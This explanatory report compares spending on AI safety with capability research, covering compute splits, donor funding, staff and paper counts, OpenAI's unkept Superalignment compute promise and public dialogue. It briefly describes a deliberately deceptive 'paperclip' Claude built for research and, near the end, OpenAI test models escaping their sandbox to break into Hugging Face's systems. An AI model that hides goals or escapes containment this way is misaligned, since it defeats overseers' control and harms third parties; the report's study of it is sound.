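# Spending on AI safety research compared with capability research, and the case for public dialogue about AI development

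## What is being compared, and who decides

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models of their day. They need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, which people in the field measure in chips, hours of chip time or the cost of either. Each lab's leaders divide its compute among making models more capable, making them less likely to cause serious harm, and running finished models for customers.

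Since at least 2015, some researchers and donors have argued that safety gets too small a share of spending on AI research. Others answer that the comparison is misleading because safety and capability research overlap, or that a larger safety budget is the wrong remedy. A separate complaint is that a few companies have the power to decide the split among themselves, though the consequences could affect everyone.

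### What a frontier lab does with its compute

When someone asks ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet formula, chips in a data centre run a finished model to produce the answer. Engineers call this inference. Serving customers this way brings in the revenue, but it takes well under half of the compute at the two labs with usable figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. The estimate is based on press reports of investor documents from September 2024, so part of it was a projection. Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company had to disclose its finances before selling shares. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half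 of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving customers, and at least 66% on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Capability research is work meant to make AI models able to do more, including training stronger models. The clearest example is pretraining, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A lab builds a very large computer and uses it to train a model to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of data. It then applies further techniques to draw out particular skills. Researchers track progress with perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. It has since dropped below 0.8, and strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared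 as it fell. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs for released models made up roughly 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. A comparison of safety spending with "the cost of training a model" therefore uses a total several times too small.

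Safety research is work meant to make AI models less likely to cause serious harm. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was building a version of the company's model Claude designed to deceive its users. Its public goal was to be helpful, and its secret goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deceit. This is alignment research, the part of safety research that aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Anthropic also counts interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation (testing models) as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

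Some work is both safety and capability research. The "standard training" in Hubinger's experiment was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Workers hired by a lab judge a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the lab uses that second model to train the first. The trained model is less likely to produce something harmful, and it is also a far better product because it does what people ask. When Anthropic published figures in September 2026, it counted work as capability research if it served both purposes equally, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Another lab could count the same work as safety research and look much more careful. Capability gained as a side effect of safety research is called spillover, and it would be a problem for any regulator who tried to set a minimum for safety spending.

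Anthropic's reason for existing further blurs the line between safety and capability spending. Its founders hold that a company cannot lead on safety with theory alone and has to build advanced models itself. The argument has some merit, since Hubinger could hardly have studied deception in a model too weak to deceive. But it sets no limit, so it could be used to count every training run as a safety expense.

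### Four things to count

People who compare safety research with capability research count money, compute, staff or published papers. The result is a safety share, which is the part of some total that goes to safety research. The share means little unless the reader knows which total was used.

A hypothetical lab has 1,000 researchers, 150 of whom work on safety, so its safety share is 15% by staff. Those 150 mostly experiment on small or existing models and use only 4% of the research compute. The lab treats its capability results as trade secrets but publishes its safety results freely, so half of its papers are about safety. It could accurately report a safety share of 50%, 15% or 4% for the same year. Including the compute used to serve customers in the total would lower the 4% to under 3%. The safety share of spending would be close to the compute figure if chips cost the lab much more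 than salaries. None of these figures would settle whether the lab does enough, since the compute share may be low only because safety work depends more on thought than on chips, and the paper share may be high only because the lab leaves its capability work unpublished.

News reports can easily omit the total that a percentage refers to. Soni reported that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used *for AI research* went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote for Bloomberg that 6 to 12% of the company's "computing resources" went toward "safety monitoring". Research used about two thirds of Anthropic's compute, so 6% of research compute is closer to 4% of the total. Safety monitoring is also a narrower category than safety research.

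### Safety funding before 2023

Organised funding for AI safety research began about a decade ago, and it came from outside the labs. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit in Boston, held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Leading AI researchers signed it, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million. Nearly 300 applicants sought a share of the money. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the institute chose 37 teams that July to receive about $7 million. Teams at Berkeley, Oxford and elsewhere set out to build AI systems that learn what people want by observing their behaviour. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions. Other grants went to research on economics and autonomous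 weapons, so not all of the $7 million would count as safety spending today. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that all investment until then had gone into making systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015).

A little under $1.2 million of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which advises the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna on their giving. Its staff had concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Their published account also describes difficulties. Very strong proposals were scarcer than the institute's figures had suggested. The organisers told finalists that bids under $100,000 stood a better chance, and some strong groups from leading institutions withdrew. Deep learning, the technique behind all of today's frontier models, was under-represented among the winners. The first round therefore already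 raised the question of absorptive capacity, meaning how much money a field can spend well in a given period.

The next large step came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI could spend the grant as it liked, and Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work aimed to advance the state of the art. Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years or so, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

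Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that worked almost entirely on alignment, received $3.75 million over three years that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Critics have since objected that the OpenAI grant helped to speed up the race it was supposed to make safer. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, which is plausible given its backers. The effect of the board seat is harder to judge because boards talk in private. The total for AI safety funding in 2017 depends more on whether the $30 million is included than on any other entry.

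The people involved were closely connected. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei now runs Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India reports that he and Tuna later moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

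### Who decides

The leaders of each company decide how to split its compute. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic treats its compute as a single pool and does not disclose how it divides the pool between training, research and customers. Customers want more than the company can supply, so chips used for safety experiments could have earned money instead. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that while a lab holds back, competitors can win its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI did pause its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, at real expense, but nobody outside the company could have compelled it to. Anthropic's present split is partly a response to what its rivals do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company expects its figures to shift if labs coordinated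 on pacing, that is, on deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models.

Investors influence the size of the total, and some have several interests at once. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In 2017, $30 million gave donors a say in decisions. That would have covered less than a day of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, and donors now work mostly from outside, through research grants, policy advocacy and lobbying.

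Governments could overrule all of them, but the United States, where most of these companies are based, has so far mostly chosen not to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Donald Trump's administration has encouraged the labs to police themselves. Ghaffary writes that when Amodei asked for regulation in September 2026, Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies would pace themselves. In a November post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Altman wrote that labs had agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards. Companies would still decide how to divide their compute between safety and capability research under such an agreement.

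### Where the public comes in

Members of the public buy AI products, vote and answer surveys. Rodriguez cites a finding that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. None of this gives them a direct say in how a lab uses its chips, and most of what they know about the risks comes from the AI companies.

People often confuse different kinds of public engagement. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) sorts them by the direction in which information travels, which is a useful way to tell them apart here.

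- **Transparency** means publishing information about what a lab does, or giving outsiders access to it. Information travels from the lab outwards, and people learn something without gaining a say.
- **Polling** collects the opinions that a sample of the population already holds. The people polled need not have thought about the matter before the question came.
- **Consultation** invites comments on a proposal. Those who respond choose themselves, as the Council of Europe's *Glossary* points out, so people with a strong interest are likely to be over-represented.
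- **Public dialogue** is organised discussion in which members of the public, experts and decision-makers exchange reasons before a decision is made. Information travels both ways, and anyone may change their mind, including the organisers.

Britain has run public dialogues on science since 2004 through a state programme, Sciencewise. Under the rules in Sciencewise's *The Government's Approach to Public Dialogue on Science and Technology*, a dialogue must have a clear link to a coming decision, with someone ready to listen. It informs the decision, but ministers or other officials still make it.

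The programme's favourite example concerns an IVF technique that uses genetic material from three people to stop mothers passing on mitochondrial disease. In 2012 the British fertility regulator commissioned a dialogue that gathered the views of more than 1,000 members of the public and almost 2,000 other stakeholders. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015. Weeks (2026), in *Sciencewise*, credits the dialogue for the lack of controversy, because it brought out people's moral worries early enough for the rules to address them. Weeks may give it too much credit, since Weeks directs the programme and there is no comparison case without a dialogue. The example still shows a regulator consulting the public before a legislature with power over the matter voted.

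No equivalent regulator or vote governs a frontier lab's compute budget. A dialogue about that budget would need either a company that bound itself to listen or a government that claimed some authority over how the budget is split between safety and capability research. Two questions therefore have to be answered together: how much of a lab's money, compute and staff should go to safety, and who, apart from the people who run and finance the lab, should have a say in it.

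## How much goes to safety: counts of money, people and papers

Nobody tracks AI safety research as a whole. The available figures come from donors, people who study scientific publishing, and volunteers, and each group had to decide for itself what counts as safety. Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from about 0.1% to about 8%, depending on what is counted and what total it is compared with.

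### People

The most detailed headcount is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). It estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which covers policy, governance and advocacy. Two people working half time count as one full-time equivalent. The figures for 2022 were about 300 and 100. Technical staff therefore doubled in three years, growing about 26% a year. The whole field grew from 400 to 1,100, or about 40% a year, because non-technical staff increased fivefold.

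McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. About 240 of the technical staff work at organisations that started in 2023 or later, including 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. So a good part of the growth is real, though some of the rest may come from a more thorough search in 2025 than in 2022.

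McAleese's fitted curve for 2010 to 2025 gives a lower growth rate for technical staff, 21% a year. But the published table has only one staff figure for each organisation, next to its founding date, so a curve drawn from it can show new organisations opening but not existing ones growing. It would look the same even if Anthropic's safety team had doubled between 2022 and 2025.

The entries for the frontier labs look too low. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, and has no entry for Anthropic among the non-technical organisations. By this count, OpenAI has half as many technical safety staff as Apart Research, a non-profit that runs short research events. Outsiders can do little more than guess at these numbers, because many people at the labs work on both safety and products. If the four companies had 400 technical safety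 staff instead of 90, the technical total would rise to about 900.

Readers of McAleese's count found both undercounts and overcounts. One reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, said the group had about 18 technical staff, while McAleese had listed 10. The same reader said the count left out Chinese groups and academics who work on safety full time without using the label. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant risks. McAleese agreed that the total covers people at AI safety organisations and is only a proxy for the size of the field.

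### Money

The best available figure for charitable funding of AI safety comes from *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. The non-profit's best guess is that donors had given less than $5 billion in total by the middle of 2026.

The estimate starts from one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had given away a little over $6 billion by then. More than half had gone to other causes, leaving at most roughly $3 billion for AI safety. Coefficient supplied well over half of all AI safety funding up to 2024, and no other donor comes close to it in size. If its share was 60%, all donors together gave at most about $5 billion, and the true figure could be a good deal lower. The estimate leaves out private grants, which the guide's author looked for and judged to be small.

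Yearly figures are less complete. 80,000 Hours puts donations in 2017 at about $9 million. In 2025 Coefficient alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. If Coefficient still supplied more than half of the money in 2025, charitable funding that year was somewhere between $400 million and $800 million. The guide discloses that Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the guide's author. The guide also argues that the field needs more people to give money away, and fast growth supports that argument. None of this makes the numbers wrong, but Coefficient supplied the $400 million figure privately, and nobody outside Coefficient has checked it.

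The 2017 figure cannot include Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because one year's share of that grant, $10 million, exceeds the entire figure. Charitable funding grew at least 44-fold between 2017 and 2025, or at least 21-fold if that $10 million is added to the 2017 figure.

Besides charities, governments fund bodies such as the AI Security Institute, and the labs fund their own safety research, though how much they spend is mostly unknown. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors gives no figure for safety research, but warns that such research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns are unclear.

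Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute in one week of July went to safety. If the same share applied to the $5.9 billion, the company would have spent about $350 million on compute for safety in six months, nearly as much as the field's largest donor gave in all of 2025. That week may not be typical, and Anthropic's definition of safety may not match a donor's. Still, the charitable total probably leaves out a large part, and perhaps most, of what the world spends on safety research.

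### Papers

Published papers are easier to count than people or money, and a reader can look up each one. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety*, analysts first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules to predict those labels, many based on keywords, and kept the rules that were right for at least 74% of the articles they flagged. It trained a model on the rules' predictions and used it to sort every English-language AI article in its database.

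ETO's definition of safety research is deliberately broad, covering any work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few bad side effects. Papers on keeping a self-driving car's vision accurate in fog or on bias in credit scoring would count. Most of this work has little to do with the serious harms that worry the people in McAleese's table, so ETO's figures are best read as an upper limit for published work on those harms.

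The newest data cover 2019 to 2024. In ETO's *AI safety*, authors at American institutions contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so about 3% are on safety.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, a share of about 2%. The rise from 2% to 3% may be partly due to changes ETO made between the two counts. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that ETO had improved its database and its sorting of research fields. The growth rates within the new data are better evidence because they come from a single version of the database.

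| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Nine countries are in ETO's top ten for both AI safety research and AI research as a whole. In all nine, safety articles grew faster than AI articles overall, so safety's share rose, though from a low base. The Chinese figures may be less reliable because ETO has little access to publications in Chinese.

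A simple count of articles gives a minor conference paper the same weight as a landmark result. Safety articles in ETO's 2018–2023 data averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. Weighting each article by its citations would raise the safety share for those years from about 2% to about 3.5%.

Unpublished work is a bigger gap. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* objected to an earlier ETO count on the grounds that not all safety research ends in a public paper, and that technology companies would argue safety is part of everything they build. That is fair, but companies also keep capability research secret, which raises safety's share of published work. At Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Meta, between 7% and 9% of the AI articles in ETO's data are about safety, well above the world average. These companies may do more safety research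 than universities do, or they may be more willing to publish it than the research behind their products.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers a narrower and more prestigious set of papers. It includes all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards. An AI model read each title and abstract and sorted the paper into one of four classes. Fairness had its own class, as did truthfulness and explainability, so the definition of safety is much closer to the one that donors and labs use.

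By this measure, safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 0.3% in 2019, when there were 9 such papers, to 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS still to come. Most of the growth came after 2023, when the share was only 1.5%. It reached 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. Part of the rise may be a change of vocabulary. Once "safety" became a selling point, authors had a reason to put it in their abstracts, and a model that reads only titles and abstracts would count those papers as safety research. But relabelling is unlikely to explain all of a 25-fold rise.

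Most of the new papers come from outside the organisations that McAleese counted. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 whose full text was available in 2026. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* estimates that it misses about 10% of these links. Even so, the counts support the reader from Berkeley who said that a list of safety organisations leaves out most of the academics. A grant for one more researcher at a safety non-profit is now a small addition to a large body of work.

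Counts of conference papers understate some kinds of safety research. In eight years, the three conferences accepted 657 papers on interpretability, 9 on "control" (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned) and 5 on "model organisms" (models that researchers have made flawed on purpose, such as the deceptive version of Claude that Hubinger built at Anthropic). Much of the work on the rarer topics appears in company reports and blog posts, which nobody has counted in the same way.

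Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks "responsible AI", which includes safety as well as privacy, fairness and transparency, and finds papers by keyword. Responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at the general AI conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. This is compatible with the rise in safety research if safety has displaced neighbouring topics, and there is some sign that it has. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of papers on "security and safety" grew by 23%, compared with 13% for fairness and 14% for transparency, though papers on privacy, a smaller topic, grew by 33%.

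The two methods still give different growth rates. A keyword search by Stanford HAI showed a 23% rise in papers on security and safety, while the AI model's count of safety papers doubled over the same year, from 370 to 744. The sets of conferences differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. As a result, there are respectable sources both for the claim that safety research is booming and for the claim that it is falling behind the rest of the field.

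### What to divide by

Someone has already counted all the AI papers, but there is no such ready total for money. The easiest figure to find is the capital spending of the largest technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Coefficient's $400 million is about 0.1% of that.

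The comparison is misleading because capital spending pays for data centres and chips, most of which are never used for AI research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google used about half of its machine-learning compute for its cloud business. In mid-2025, Meta was using about half of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. The labs also use part of their own compute to serve customers. A chip bought in 2025 also works for years, whereas a salary paid in 2025 buys one year of research.

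A better total is the labs' research spending, which nobody publishes for the whole industry. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Research and training took at least half of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and about 70% of OpenAI's in 2024. If research took 50% to 70% of the spending at both companies, they spent a combined $12 billion to $16 billion on it, and Coefficient's $400 million is about 2.5% to 3.4% of that.

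That sum covers only two labs and no salaries. OpenAI and Anthropic had perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five biggest labs together had somewhat under half. If the other three spend in proportion, the figure falls to around 1%, which is still about ten times the result from capital spending.

Nobody seems to have counted capability researchers, but conference attendance offers a crude substitute for comparing staff numbers. Stanford HAI reports that NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, drew 26,380 people in 2025. The 16 conferences Stanford HAI tracks drew 101,120 in total, counting people once for each conference they attended. McAleese's figure of 600 technical safety staff is 2.3% of the NeurIPS attendance and 0.6% of the total. These percentages give little more than the order of magnitude, because attendees include students, recruiters and safety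 researchers, and many people at frontier labs don't attend.

| Safety figure, 2025 | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's grants, over $400 million | Capital spending of four technology companies, about $410 billion | 0.1% |
| Coefficient's grants, over $400 million | Research compute of the five biggest labs, very roughly $30 billion to $40 billion | about 1% |
| Coefficient's grants, over $400 million | Research compute of OpenAI and Anthropic, $12 billion to $16 billion | 2.5% to 3.4% |
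| Technical safety staff, about 600 | Attendance at 16 AI conferences, 101,120 | 0.6% |
| Technical safety staff, about 600 | Attendance at NeurIPS, 26,380 | 2.3% |
| Safety papers at three conferences, 744 | All papers they accepted, 12,249 | 6.1% |

The highest figure in the table is about 60 times the lowest, though all of them describe the same year. Whichever total is used, the money rows don't show how a lab divides its own budget, because Coefficient's grants are not part of what the labs spend. Adding the labs' safety spending to the grants would raise all three results, probably by a lot. For the argument over lab budgets, research spending is the right total, because a lab's leaders could move money from it to safety. The labs would have to publish both their safety spending and their research spending before anyone could calculate safety's share.

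### Rising or falling

Safety's share of papers is rising in ETO's count and in the count that covers the three machine-learning conferences. Stanford HAI's keyword data suggests a fall in 2025, because papers on security and safety grew by 23% while the three conferences accepted about 38% more papers of all kinds. Whether safety's share of the money is rising depends on the total used for comparison. Coefficient plans to give about two and a half times as much in 2026 as it gave in 2025. Capital spending at the largest technology companies grows by about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI, so Coefficient's giving would rise from about 0.10% of that spending to about 0.14%. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before, so the same donations would fall from 2.5% of OpenAI's compute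 spending to 2%. Anthropic's compute bill is growing even faster, and was nearly four times as large in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025.

Growth in staff is just as hard to interpret. Technical safety staff grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. That is much faster than AI publications as a whole, which grew by 6.3% in 2024 by Stanford HAI's count, but slower than papers accepted at the three machine-learning conferences, which grew by about 35% a year over the same three years. Without a count of capability researchers, we can't tell which of these rates is closer to the growth in their numbers.

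There is less evidence about safety's share of research inside the labs, and some of it suggests a decline. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tracks the share of the companies' published research that is about safety. That share has risen slightly at Google DeepMind but fallen steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. The author took the decline as a sign that Anthropic's reputation dates mainly from around 2023, but also suggested that the safety share of its research may be unchanged and its product teams may simply have more to announce.

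## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its compute

Outsiders mostly have to infer the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety from staff lists, papers and occasional disclosures. But in July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, and promised to put 20% of the compute it had secured so far into the team's work over four years.

The team was to work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any person, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, argued in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods would fail on such a system. RLHF depends on human judgement, and people cannot reliably judge work that is beyond them. Sutskever and Leike planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. This is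 why OpenAI promised compute rather than money or staff.

OpenAI's offer was generous. Leike, until then its head of alignment, said a fifth of the compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). If research took about 70% of OpenAI's compute in 2023, as it did in 2024, the promise came to about 29% of its research compute.

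The team's best-known result came in December 2023. Since there was no superintelligent model to test, the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a strong one in place of the superintelligence. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model of about GPT-2's ability, which were often wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but considerably worse than it would have with better supervision.

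### Refused requests

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after the announcement. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune that Leike also urged the colleagues who stayed to change the company's culture. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other work.

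*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on about six people who knew the Superalignment team's work. They said the team's compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and never came close to 20%. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budget rounds, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions.

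Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, which left the team without the one member who had enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage began in the team's first days, in which case the boardroom fight can't fully explain it.

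All these people spoke anonymously, and some may have had grievances. But Leike made the same complaint in public, and several of the others feared losing their OpenAI shares if the company identified them. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. So the evidence is fairly strong that the team never got its 20%.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to match the stakes, and described an approach that relied more on testing models under development than on theories about future ones.

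That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether and how it would honour the promise and, if it would not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that the company still upheld the promise. He added that OpenAI had always meant the compute for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. The passage included no figure for how much compute those efforts had used so far.

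### What the 20% was a share of

One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. The figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The table assumes that this was 100 units and that the company's compute then triples every year. OpenAI expected its spending on compute to roughly triple in 2026, so the assumption is reasonable. The table compares a team that holds 20 units throughout with one that receives the same 20 units over four years, five each year.

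| Date | Company's compute | Share of a team with 20 units | Share of a team with 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| July 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| July 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

On the second reading, OpenAI would also have had a reason to wait. Lending 20 units for a year would take a fifth of the company's compute in the first year but only 0.7% in the fourth. The fourth year runs until July 2027, so in this example OpenAI could have given the effort nothing for three years and still kept its promise by lending the 20 units in the fourth.

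Few people seem to have understood the promise this way. The senators asked about 20% of OpenAI's "computing resources" without mentioning 2023, and Bloomberg's report used the same phrase. Kwon's letter accurately referred to resources the company "had secured", but this wording was unlikely to correct anyone who did not already know the difference.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. OpenAI promised it to the new team's effort in one sentence, and in another to the problem of aligning superintelligence, which it expected many teams to work on. Kwon was therefore right that the promise did not belong to a single team. But the announcement described safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate and already under way, whereas the letter referred to AI safety in general. That category is broad enough to include a good deal of RLHF, which OpenAI would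 have paid for anyway.

OpenAI did not keep the promise as people close to the team understood it. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept the promise as written, largely because the wording is vague.

A checkable version of the promise might commit OpenAI to using at least 10% of its research and training chip-hours each year on a published list of kinds of safety work. The company would report the result every March, and an outside auditor would confirm it. The share could not shrink unnoticed, because it would be measured against a named total that grows with the company. The list would make it harder to relabel product work as safety, and the yearly report would stop the company from leaving everything to the end. An auditor could settle the kind of dispute that arose between Kahn's sources and Kwon. OpenAI budgets compute every quarter, so it probably has most of the records an auditor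 would need. A law that required a minimum share would also need a named total, a published list, a yearly report and an outside auditor.

### The case for changing course

OpenAI had legitimate reasons to reconsider the pledge. The 2023 announcement predicted that the team's research priorities would change substantially. Other parts of the company were also about to need more compute. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that in mid-2023, around the time of the pledge, OpenAI's researchers saw the first results that made them confident they could scale up reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. This valuable new use for its chips gave the company a reason to want some of them back.

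A fixed share can also waste compute, because a team with a quota to fill may run bigger experiments than its research needs. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing real models looks better in hindsight, since the incidents that alarmed OpenAI in 2026 involved models it was testing or using for research.

None of this explains why OpenAI refused the team's requests for more compute when the team was far below the promised 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the team's more ambitious ideas stalled for lack of compute. If OpenAI had concluded that 20% was too much, it could have announced a lower figure and explained why, but it told the senators that the promise stood.

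### Safety teams since 2024

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. Around the time Superalignment ended, it set up a safety and security committee to review its processes. By August 2024 nearly half the staff working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person) had left, according to a former researcher cited in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). That October the company closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for such systems. A Mission Alignment team, formed in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, lasted until February 2026.

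When a company closes a team, the members may continue their work elsewhere in the company, but it no longer has people whose job is to argue for that work when managers allocate chips. Superalignment had already suffered from losing Sutskever's influence. OpenAI still has a safety systems group, under Saachi Jain, and funds some outside research through the British government's Alignment Project. In an August 2026 post, OpenAI wrote that it was investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but did not give the share of its resources going to safety.

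### The pauses of 2026

That post, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), announced something more drastic than a change of budget. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills had escaped from their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that on 7 August an unreleased model, Astra, did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own rules.

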